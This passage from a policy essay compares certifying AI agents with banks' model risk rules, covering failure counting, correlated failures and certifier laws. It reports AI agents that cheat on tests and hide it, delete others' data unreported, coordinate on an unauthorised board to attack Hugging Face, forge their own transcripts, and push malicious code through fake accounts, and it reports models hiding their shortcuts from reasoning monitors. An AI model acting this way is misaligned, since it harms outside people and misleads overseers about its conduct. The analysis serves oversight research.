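The blast radius is how much the action can reach, such as the number of accounts or payments. If each action has a probability h of being harmful, the probability of at least one harmful action in T actions is:

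1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

Suppose the payments agent has a one in 10,000 chance of failing on each payment. Over a month of 1,000 payments, the probability of at least one failure is 9.5%. Nagaraj and Lee write that doubling the number of actions more than doubles this probability, but their formula gives 18.1% for 2,000 payments, slightly less than double.

Severity depends on how much of the harm people can repair. If staff notice 90% of wrong payments in time and recover the money in half of those cases, they recover 45% on average, so a wrong payment of €160 costs €88. If the fault affects 20 payments before someone stops the agent, the expected harm is 0.095 × €88 × 20, or about €170 a month. A clerk's wages for the same work would be far higher, so on these figures the company should let the agent work alone.

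Multiplying the averages of the three factors understates the expected harm if the factors rise together. A fraudster who hides instructions in an invoice makes a harmful payment more likely, sends the money where the bank can't recover it, and repeats the trick until someone notices. In a simulation by Nagaraj and Lee, the average harm was 2.1 times the product of the separate averages. Attacks occurred in 3% of the simulated episodes but accounted for 98% of the worst 1%. Nagaraj and Lee chose the inputs for illustration, so the results are not forecasts, but the same mechanism made UBS's bond insurers weak protection.

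Fraudsters can also learn from failed attempts, sending the agent slightly different invoices until one works, whereas markets don't search a bank's VaR model for weaknesses. A clean record from last quarter is therefore weaker evidence for an agent than for a risk model. The best answer is to rely less on the record and more on limits. If the bank enforces the daily cap and staff notice an attack within three days, the loss is at most €30,000, however likely the attack was to succeed.

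### Substitutes for capital

Nagaraj and Lee argue that there can be no equivalent of bank capital for agents. A euro of capital covers a euro of loss wherever it arises. But there is no agreed way to weigh a leaked customer record against a misdirected payment, and extra staff to review payments can't restore deleted data. Capital also works only if money can make good the loss, which is untrue of some harm that agents can do.

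They prove that, in their model, no amount of spending on detection or repair can bring the risk of irreversible harm within an acceptable limit, so only prevention works. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that review cannot stop the irreversible action. If a clerk has to approve a payment before the bank sends it, the clerk can stop it. The result is therefore an argument against letting an agent act first and checking afterwards, but not against prior approval by an attentive person.

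For the payments agent, most of the possible harm is a loss of money, so something like capital would work. The company could set aside €30,000, make the agent's supplier promise to compensate it for losses, or buy insurance. An insurer would have a financial reason to examine the agent closely, and if it charged less for tighter limits, the company would have a reason to keep them.

Insurance works less well if many customers use the same AI model. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 companies for €30,000 each and expects 1% of them to claim the full amount in a year. Its expected claims are €3 million. If all the companies rely on one model and a single fault affects every agent, the claims come to €300 million. The insurer must hold a great deal of capital against such failures, exclude them from its policies or risk bankruptcy. To decide how much capital is enough, someone has to estimate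 the probability of a shared failure that may never have happened, and supervisors have the same difficulty with a bank's worst year in 1,000.

For harm that money can't repair, an approval could instead borrow the idea of the output floor and set a minimum of human control that no test result can remove. However good the payments agent's record became, a person would still have to approve new suppliers, changes of bank details and payments above, say, €50,000. Someone would also keep the power to switch the agent off, which Feng and colleagues retain even at level 5. Where possible, Nagaraj and Lee would remove the dangerous ability altogether, for example by using an account that cannot send money abroad.

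Such a floor restricts good agents as well as bad ones, just as the output floor constrains a bank whose model is accurate. Feng and colleagues accept that, for some tasks, developers may be able to show that human intervention makes the result worse. The floor also gives no protection if the person approves everything by habit.

These are reasons to apply the floor to a few rare and consequential actions. A company that adds four suppliers a week can phone each one to confirm its bank details. If the floor covered all 2,000 invoices a month, the clerk would probably go back to approving them without checking.

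### Models that change and come from a supplier

Banks can run an approved model for years, and many build their own. But AI developers often release new versions within months, and the company using the agent may not know what has changed. If every new version needed a three-month trial, the company might finish testing one just as the supplier withdrew it. According to Morrison Foerster, under the OCC framework banks may need to adapt the scope, frequency and independence of their checks when models come from outside or change continuously.

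The company could insist on a contract that keeps the same version running until the company agrees to a change. It could also save the invoices from its first trial, including the forged ones, and run them through each new version overnight. The test would catch many new faults, though probably not a new kind of fraud. Banks rely on similar comparisons when a vendor won't disclose its method.

Another solution is for a certifier to test the AI model once on behalf of all its users, so that each company needs approval only for its own tools, data and limits. This would be much cheaper than having thousands of companies test the same model, and the certifier might get access that no single customer could demand. But if the certifier missed a fault, every company using the model would be exposed to it.

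Nagaraj and Lee show that losses average out over a large number of companies if each company's agent fails independently, but not if the fault is in a model they all use, however many companies there are. Danielsson's argument about banks that measure risk in the same way raises a similar worry. Using several suppliers helps, but Nagaraj and Lee add that agents with different models can still fail together if they rely more on one another's output under stress.

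A certifier that examines one company at a time will not see this danger. A public register of which organisations use which models would at least show where they depend on the same one, but someone would still need the authority to act on it.

### Basel tools for AI developers

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, applies the banking comparison to the developers themselves. The proposal covers the AI systems that leading developers use internally for research, testing and production, which often include their most capable models. It would not directly cover the payments agent, but it could reveal problems in the model before the supplier sold it to anyone. Mehta translates six tools from the Basel rules and related banking practice:

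| Tool in banking | Mehta's version for AI |
|---|---|
| More capital for riskier assets | More testing, audits and restrictions for riskier systems |
| Stricter rules for banks whose failure would endanger the whole system | Stricter rules for the most important AI developers |
| Extra capital during credit booms | Tighter controls while AI capabilities are advancing quickly |
| Public reports on risk and capital | Public reports on computing power, safety tests and incidents |
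| "Living wills", which are plans for closing a failing bank | Plans for safely interrupting or retiring a dangerous model |
| Technical expertise in the central bank | A government unit able to check developers' claims |

The size of the safety buffer in the first row would depend on three measures. The first, "effective compute-at-risk", estimates how much damage a system could do. It multiplies the computing power used to train the system by scores between 0 and 1 for its autonomy and its reach. The second, "cumulative red-team hours", counts the time experts have spent trying to make the system misbehave, with more weight for independent testers and those with fuller access. The third scores how consistently the system behaves safely under pressure.

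Mehta's buffers would require a developer with a high-risk system to test it for longer, isolate it from networks or remove some of its tools. The buffers contain no money and can't absorb a loss, so they work more like a permitted scope than like capital. This fits Nagaraj and Lee's argument that prevention has to replace capital.

Mehta expects developers to manipulate the measures, as banks manipulated their risk weights. The formula for compute-at-risk makes this tempting, because a developer that halves its scores for both autonomy and reach cuts the result by three-quarters without changing the system. Mehta proposes a standard table for assigning the scores, modelled on the standardised approach. Developers would publish the result from the table next to their own, and outside auditors could check both. A minimum score for reach would also prevent a very capable model from counting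 as harmless just because its developer currently keeps it isolated.

The weights for testing create a better incentive. In Mehta's provisional figures, an hour of testing with full access to the model counts five times as much as an hour through the public interface. A developer that wants credit for 1,000 hours of outside testing therefore has a reason to give testers full access. But hours measure effort, so a developer could still earn the credit by hiring testers who find nothing.

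Mehta acknowledges that the comparison has limits. AI capability does not appear on an auditable balance sheet, and no market reprices a developer's risk every day. Capabilities can change within weeks, which leaves supervisors little time for judgement, and no central bank can step in to contain a spreading failure.

Mehta also considers the objection that ratios and tiers borrowed from banking could give "false assurance" when the conditions that make them work are missing. Mehta replies that developers and governments would first try the measures in a voluntary pilot, with exercises designed to expose the measures' faults. That is a reasonable answer for a pilot, but it would not justify a government granting more autonomy based on the scores before anyone had shown that they predict failures.

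## Whether AI failures can be counted like exceptions

To withdraw an agent's permission after too many bad results, someone has to recognise and count those results. Bank supervisors can count a VaR model's exceptions for four reasons. The bank commits to a figure before the day's trading begins. By the next day, its accounts show whether the loss exceeded that figure. There are about 250 such comparisons a year. They also come from the bank's real portfolio in real markets, so the model is tested under the conditions in which it is used.

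### Whether agents meet the four conditions

An agent that pays invoices doesn't forecast anything, so people have to supply the prediction. Before the trial starts, the company and the certifier could write down that the agent will send no more than one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. They also have to agree on what counts as a failure, which can be hard. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's Astra model play chess and told it that the game would measure its ability. The model used a chess engine installed on the computer in all 20 games and never disclosed it. When Hoang defined "your own ability" in the instructions as what the model could work out for itself, it used the engine in none of five games. An evaluator who recorded 20 cases of cheating in the first version would partly have been counting the effects of a vague instruction, although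 vagueness doesn't explain why the model left the engine out of its reports.

An agent could also report the probability that each payment is correct, and the company could backtest those probabilities as a bank backtests its VaR. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, are wary of relying on such reports and would shut a system down based on confidence signals measured inside the model instead.

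Failures also have to be visible to be counted. A supplier who hasn't been paid will complain, so a wrong payment usually comes to light within weeks. Cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, may never come to light, because an agent that cheats passes the check without doing the work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, uses an AI monitor to read each run and flag any step outside the rules. It treats the resulting counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, gives a similar warning about its own figures. According to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 cybersecurity runs (14.1%), and the lowest rate among the five models was 7.8%. The models did not always admit breaking the rules when the testers asked them.

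Agents provide many more trials than banks' risk models do. The payments agent makes about 1,000 small payments a month, as many as a bank has trading days in four years. But it isn't always obvious what counts as a trial. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems during security tests. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. The rate is one incident per 47,000 transcripts on the first search and one per 120 million on the last. The second rate is lower mainly because only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed any sign of internet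 access, so in most of them the model had no chance to fail.

The fourth condition, that trials resemble use, is the hardest to meet. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that when a developer calls a model safer than the one before, it usually means the model scored better on tests somebody built. Small details of those tests can change the result. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test was faulty, so that correct code failed it and only forbidden tricks could pass. In one version, 4 of 68 agents cheated. In another, whose instructions included a sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 did. A certifier whose test left out that sentence could report a failure rate seven times too low for a company whose instructions included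 it.

The system may also change after the test. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that model validation in finance assumes stable behaviour between reviews, which a system that keeps retraining violates. Trials of last year's version of such a system are weak evidence about how this year's version will behave.

### The bank test applied to cheating rates

In early December 2026 the security firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests of AI models. One test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent told to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

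Suppose a supervisor treated each case of cheating as an exception, ran 250 independent trials, and used the zones that apply to a bank's 99% VaR. The table gives the expected number of exceptions for three of the agents and the probability that each agent would fall in each zone.

| Agent | Cheating rate | Expected exceptions | Green (0 to 4) | Amber (5 to 9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
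| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 2 | 95% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 10 | 2% | 40% | 58% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 20 | Under 0.1% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

This arithmetic is an illustration, not a verdict on the three agents. Gray Swan's scenarios are not a sample of the jobs people ordinarily give agents, so a rate of 4.1% doesn't mean that agents cheat on one ordinary job in 25. The 1% standard doesn't fit agents either, because no developer has promised that its agent will cheat on only 1% of tasks, and most users would want it never to cheat.

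The rates themselves are uncertain. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which also scored 4.1%. In 250 trials, that range runs from 3 exceptions, which is in the green zone, to 19 or 20, which is well into the red zone.

An average can also hide where the failures are. An agent that always cheats in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others has the same 4% average as an agent that cheats in one run out of 25 in every scenario. A company could use the first agent by keeping it away from one kind of task, but that kind of restriction wouldn't help with the second.

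### How many clean trials are enough

A 1% failure rate is far too high for actions that can do serious harm. A certifier who wants to show a much lower rate will usually hope to see no failures, and must decide how many failure-free trials are enough.

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, because any higher rate would have made the clean record even less likely. Taking logarithms gives:

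n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the limit is:

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a certifier who sees no failures in 300 trials can put the failure rate below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

During its three-month trial, the payments agent handles about 3,000 invoices of the kind it may later pay alone. If it gets all of them right, the company can conclude that the agent will make fewer than one mistake in 1,000 invoices, or about one a month. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the trial would have to last 30 months without a mistake. If the agent made a single mistake, the trial would have to cover about 47,000 invoices, which would take nearly four years.

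Like the bank's backtest, this test rejects some good systems. An agent that fails once in 20,000 payments has half the failure rate the standard allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30,000 payments without a failure. An agent with a tenth of the allowed failure rate would still fail the test about a quarter of the time.

### What the driverless-car mileage can show

*Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars. The death rate on American roads was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to do that. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion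 miles, because the estimate would have to be based on nearly 100 deaths.

By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver, according to the company's safety data. That is less than half the minimum distance RAND gave for assessing death rates. At the average American rate, human drivers would have had 1.4 deaths over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a 25% chance of having none, so even a record without deaths would have been weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

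Injuries are common enough to count. RAND put the American rate at 77 per 100 million miles, or about 98 over the distance Waymo had driven. Waymo reported about 80% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had in the same cities, and about 90% fewer with serious injuries. Differences that large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

Nearly all of those miles, however, were on city streets, so they could not have shown how the cars would handle freeways, from which California barred them in November 2026. Waymo also kept changing its software, and adding the miles together assumes that the older versions' performance predicts that of the newer ones.

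### Failures that arrive together

All these calculations assume that one failure doesn't make another more likely. That assumption is often wrong for agents that run on the same AI model.

Suppose 100 companies use payments agents built on one model, and a certifier examines one payment from each company every day for 100 days. That makes 10,000 trials. But the payments made on the same day share a risk, since a new kind of fraud or a faulty update could affect many of the agents at once. Statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the trials in a group are unrelated and 1 if they always succeed or fail together. With n trials in groups of m, the effective sample, meaning the number of independent trials that would give as much information, is:

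n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

With groups of 100 and a correlation of 0.1, the 10,000 trials are equivalent to about 917 independent trials (10,000/10.9). If none of them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 1 in 300 instead of 1 in 3,300.

Adding companies hardly increases the effective sample. A thousand companies observed over the same 100 days would provide 100,000 trials, but an effective sample of only about 991. Observing the original 100 companies for 1,000 days would raise it to more than 9,000. Credit records pooled from many banks have the same weakness. The formula also applies to repeated tests. If runs of the same scenario had a correlation of 0.1, a test with 25 scenarios could never be equivalent to more than 250 independent trials, however many times the testers ran each scenario.

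A shared model is less of a problem if the certifier only wants to know how one version behaves under present conditions, since every trial is then a trial of that version. It becomes a problem when conditions change for all the agents at once or the agents influence one another. In Nagaraj and Lee's model of AI agents in finance, a compromised agent can persuade others as well as infect them through technical links, so cutting those links may not contain the damage.

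Vaid's experiments show how strong this influence can be. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's earlier work. Once the record contained a teammate's cheat that the automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. A certifier who tested these agents one at a time would have measured how often they cheat alone accurately, but would have badly underestimated how often they cheat in teams.

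The results may not apply to every kind of work. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Most of the agents ran on one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. When the networks of 256 moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

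Agents have also failed together outside such experiments. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The research organisation METR investigated at OpenAI's offices. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that 700 of those agents joined the attack. A supervisor who counted this as 700 failures would exaggerate how often agents start such attacks, but counting it as one failure would hide how many agents take part once an attack is under way. Bank supervisors don't face this choice because their rules count at most one exception a day.

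### Systems that behave differently in a test

Some AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. Suppose an agent recognises nine tests out of ten and never fails those, but otherwise fails once in 1,000 tasks. The tests will show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate in real use. Running more tests will make this estimate more precise but won't correct it.

Recognition can also make a system behave worse. In July 2026 AISI was testing how well models could carry out cyberattacks, with access to the open internet. Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project, then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no harm resulted. AISI's *Incident Report* counts ten runs out of 122, across several models, in which an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's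 *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) records that Mythos 5 was responsible for nine of the ten, in 43 runs. The other models had one in 79 runs, so the overall rate of 8% describes neither Mythos 5 nor the other models well. Nine in 43 is not a rate for ordinary use either, because the testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

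AISI's researchers later replayed the events in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated people who were part of the test. It often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence, though a developer might want to remove them from the count, arguing that the model took the situation for an exercise. The recommendation seems right, because a model that wrongly concludes in a test that real people are simulated could reach the same conclusion at work.

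Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also stated more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or recognition of the test explains the improvement. Counting attacks can't settle this, because the count would fall either way. A certifier could compare runs where the model mentions a test with runs where it doesn't, though a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

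### Penalties that change the record

Counting failures in order to punish them also creates an incentive to understate them. JPMorgan's London traders reduced their recorded losses by valuing their own positions generously. Training can similarly lead an AI model to understate its failures, even if nobody intends it to.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. The number of shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

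If both figures describe the same set of shortcuts, they can be used to estimate how the total changed. Of every 1,000 shortcuts the model took before the penalty, it mentioned 888 in its written reasoning and left out 112. Afterwards it mentioned about 346. If those were 63.6% of the total, the model took about 545 shortcuts and left out 198. The total would then have fallen by 46%, less than the recorded number did, while unmentioned shortcuts would have increased by more than three-quarters. Anyone relying on the written reasoning to find shortcuts would have overestimated the improvement.

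Google's case was an accident, but researchers have produced the effect on purpose. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor detected cheating by reading a model's reasoning. When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the training reward and trained hard enough, the model kept cheating but stopped revealing it in its reasoning.

A certifier can punish failures more safely by narrowing the agent's permitted scope, which puts pressure on the company without directly training the model to hide anything. The developer will still want to use the certifier's findings to improve the model. One compromise is to give the developer the results of some monitors and keep at least one other out of training. The developer would learn about fewer faults, but the certifier would have one count that training had not distorted.

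### Ways to get a better count

Counting near misses does the most to reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose the payments agent can send money to the wrong account only if it attempts the payment and the bank's list of permitted suppliers fails to block it. If the agent makes no such attempt in 300 trials, the rule of three puts its rate of attempts below 1% with 95% confidence. If the list blocks all of another 300 planted attempts, its failure rate is also below 1%. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 1 in 10,000 from 600 trials instead of 30,000, although confidence falls to about 90% because either limit could be wrong. The agent and the list must also fail independently, which they would not if a fraudster had already got a false account onto the list, because that would defeat both at once.

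Companies would have to report near misses honestly and should keep the reports where other agents can't read them. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheats in the shared record then cheated too.

Grading failures by severity keeps the trivial ones from obscuring the serious ones. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents and uses a language model to label them. It grades 41% as negligible and 3.4%, or 121 reports, as severe, meaning the harm was critical or irreversible. Nobody has verified the reports or recorded how many tasks went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate. A certifier can still use them to choose which kinds of failure to test for.

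If failures were graded by severity, a certifier could accept one late payment in 100 but no payments to fraudsters. The rule of three would still apply, because there are too few cases of severe failure to count. But grading would identify which actions need a hard limit or a person's approval, however clean the record is.

Hidden tests make it harder to prepare for the examination. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) plants opportunities to cheat in computing tasks, and software can reliably detect whether an agent has used them. This removes much of the guesswork from the count, but only for the kinds of cheating the researchers thought to plant. Even when tests are hidden, a model may recognize that a task is artificial without having seen it before.

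Monitoring agents during real work avoids artificial tasks, but the resulting estimate depends on how many failures the monitor catches. If it catches a share d of them and records none in n trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3/(n × d). A monitor that misses half the failures therefore doubles the number of trials needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000, from 30,000 to 60,000. Using more monitors may help less than expected, since Nagaraj and Lee find a limit to detection that diversification can't remove, just as it can't remove the risk from a shared model.

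Sources disagree somewhat about how easily agents could defeat a monitor. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* found that five incidents in its catalogue involved steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. The agent had not effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs in any of them, so routine monitoring could have caught all five. But METR found that the agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts and built working techniques for faking parts of them. A company should therefore keep its main record somewhere the agent can't write to, as the payments company does if it takes its records from the bank.

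Checking a random sample of the agent's work by hand is slow but hard to fool. If the company checks 100 of the 1,000 small payments each month, it will need 30 months without finding a mistake to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000. The same sample is much better at detecting a large, sudden deterioration. If a new version of the model gets 5% of payments wrong, the company has a 99% chance of finding at least one mistake in the first month, compared with about 10% if the new version gets one payment in 1,000 wrong.

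## Who would certify AI systems, and who would check the certifiers

Someone has to run the hidden tests, check the random samples and decide whether an agent keeps its permission. That could be the developer, a private certifier licensed by the government, or a public authority. A public authority approves banks' internal models, although each bank's own validators do much of the preliminary work. The American measures of 2026 mostly rely on private auditors.

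### Who chooses, who pays and who can say no

| | Developer assesses itself | Licensed private certifier | Public authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The developer | Usually the developer, from a list of licensed firms | The law |
| Who pays | The developer | Usually the developer | Taxpayers, or the industry through a levy |
| What evidence the assessor sees | Whatever managers let their staff see | Whatever the contract allows, unless a law guarantees more | Whatever the law lets the authority demand |
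| Who can stop a deployment | The developer | Nobody, unless a law, a customer or an insurer insists on a certificate | The authority, if the law gives it that power |

Self-assessment is quick, and the developer's staff know better than any outsider where a model is weak. But they work for a company that wants to release the model, just as JPMorgan's model reviewers worked for a bank that wanted a lower VaR.

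Conflicts of interest may depend more on who chooses the certifier than on who pays it. The ECB charges the banks it supervises an annual fee, so banks pay for the investigators who examine their models. But a bank can't choose another supervisor, and the ECB loses no income when it refuses a model. A private certifier could have much the same protection if someone other than the developer assigned the work.

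Clark and Hadfield make the best-known case for private certifiers in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their scheme, a government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve them. Every AI company must buy the services of one of these regulators but may choose which. The regulators compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government withdraws the licence of any regulator whose clients fall short of those outcomes. The scheme would bring in expertise that governments find hard to hire.

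The scheme works only if the government can measure outcomes. If it can't, the regulators will compete on leniency, because that is what their clients can see. For late payments or minor errors, the government could compare failure rates. Catastrophic failures are too rare for that, so a careless regulator could keep a clean record for years.

### The laws and proposals in December 2026

| Measure | Status | What it does or would do |
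|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Law | The state sets criteria for expert auditors by 2028; hiring one is optional |
| California AB 1405 | Law | Auditors must register from 2029 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law | Developers of the most advanced models must have an independent audit every year |
| Virginia HB 797 | Law | A state commission studies how to license auditors |
| EU AI Act | Law | The European Commission can test models and restrict their sale |
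| White House order of June 2026 | Executive order | Developers may give the government early access to models |
| White House accord | Voluntary promise | Six companies hire external auditors |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | The largest developers would need independent audits |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Contains a part on independent verification |
| Anthropic's federal bill | Leaked draft | Evaluators would need no licence |

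California's governor signed both of the state's laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Office of Sen. McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. A state agency then has a year to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The law's text, GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organisations charge the companies they assess market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons such as conflicts of interest or misleading reports.

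Developers don't have to hire a certifier. If someone sues a developer over harm, an audit that follows the state's standards will count as relevant evidence but won't decide the case. An early version of the bill would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Without that defence, developers have less reason to seek a certificate, but also less reason to look for a lenient certifier.

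AB 1405 covers audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may conduct one in California without registering. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an auditor may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it, and must turn down work if a financial or other tie could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing one that had employed them in the previous 12 months. A fixed period is crude, but it is much easier to enforce than a test of what could reasonably be expected to impair independence.

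Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires developers to be audited. Its law also sets rules for auditors' access to evidence and for publishing results, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* by the Transparency Coalition, which advised legislators on these laws. Virginia's legislators may consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents and access to the source code, and can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU appointed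 60 independent experts in June. These powers come closest to bank supervision, but a developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release a model.

### Voluntary promises and unfinished bills

The US government has mostly relied on voluntary review. President Trump's order of 2 June invited developers to share models with the government before release. An earlier version allowed 90 days for the review and the final one allowed 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). The order does not require a licence or approval, as Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* notes. The framework for these reviews was still confidential in September, when a coalition asked the president to release it in a letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026).

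On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six AI companies signed the White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that bank supervisors would recognise. A company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator checks the monitoring again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

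The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to aim for a board committee meeting by the end of January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also does not define who counts as an auditor or what independence requires. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this gap critical. She runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications, but she is right about the gap. The companies have four weeks to choose auditors, and California does not have to define a competent auditor until a year later.

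In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would require audits of the largest developers. OpenAI supports parts of the bill, including the audits, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI had not previously backed a federal requirement for outside assessment. The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, from the office of Rep. Obernolte (2026), is at an earlier stage, as a discussion draft dated 2 June.

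Anthropic circulated its own bill privately until Politico published it in October. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A bank supervisor, by contrast, can refuse a bank's model without proving that the bank is about to fail. The draft would also override some state laws, but Anthropic has promised to rewrite that wording.

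The power to test a model does little good if the developer can release it untested once a deadline passes. Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed US framework on this point. The framework would require the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate each leading model before release, but CAISI could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, models would be released by default, much as new drugs could go on sale under the US drug law of 1938 if the regulator did not act within 60 days.

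### Auditing a company or approving an agent

Most of these measures cover a developer's procedures. An auditor might check whether the developer wrote a safety plan, followed it and reported incidents. The company with the payments agent wants to know whether that agent, with its specific tools and limits, can safely pay small invoices alone. The audits in the table don't establish this, since a developer could pass all of them and still sell an agent that pays forged invoices.

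A certifier can approve a manufacturer's quality system and still miss faults in its products. Under EU rules, the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that made breast implants. PIP knew when the inspectors were coming and hid the cheap industrial silicone it was putting into many of the implants. The fraud came to light in 2010, after surgeons had given the implants to hundreds of thousands of women. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test the implants themselves, unless something suggested that the devices broke the rules.

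Audits of procedures can't replace a test of the product, but they are still useful, because a developer that ignores its own safety plan is risky however well its latest model scores. Desai describes a new private scheme that combines the two. It pairs SOC 2 examinations, a common audit of a company's information controls, with a certificate called AIUC-1, for which testers examine AI agents and retest them every quarter. The scheme resembles the autonomy certificates discussed earlier, but no law requires it. Among the public schemes, California's permits for driverless cars remain the clearest example of a government approving what a particular system may do on its own.

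### What METR was allowed to see and say

Outside assessors depend heavily on access to do their job. METR gets access by agreement with developers, and its work at Anthropic in 2026 shows both how much such agreements can achieve and what their limits are.

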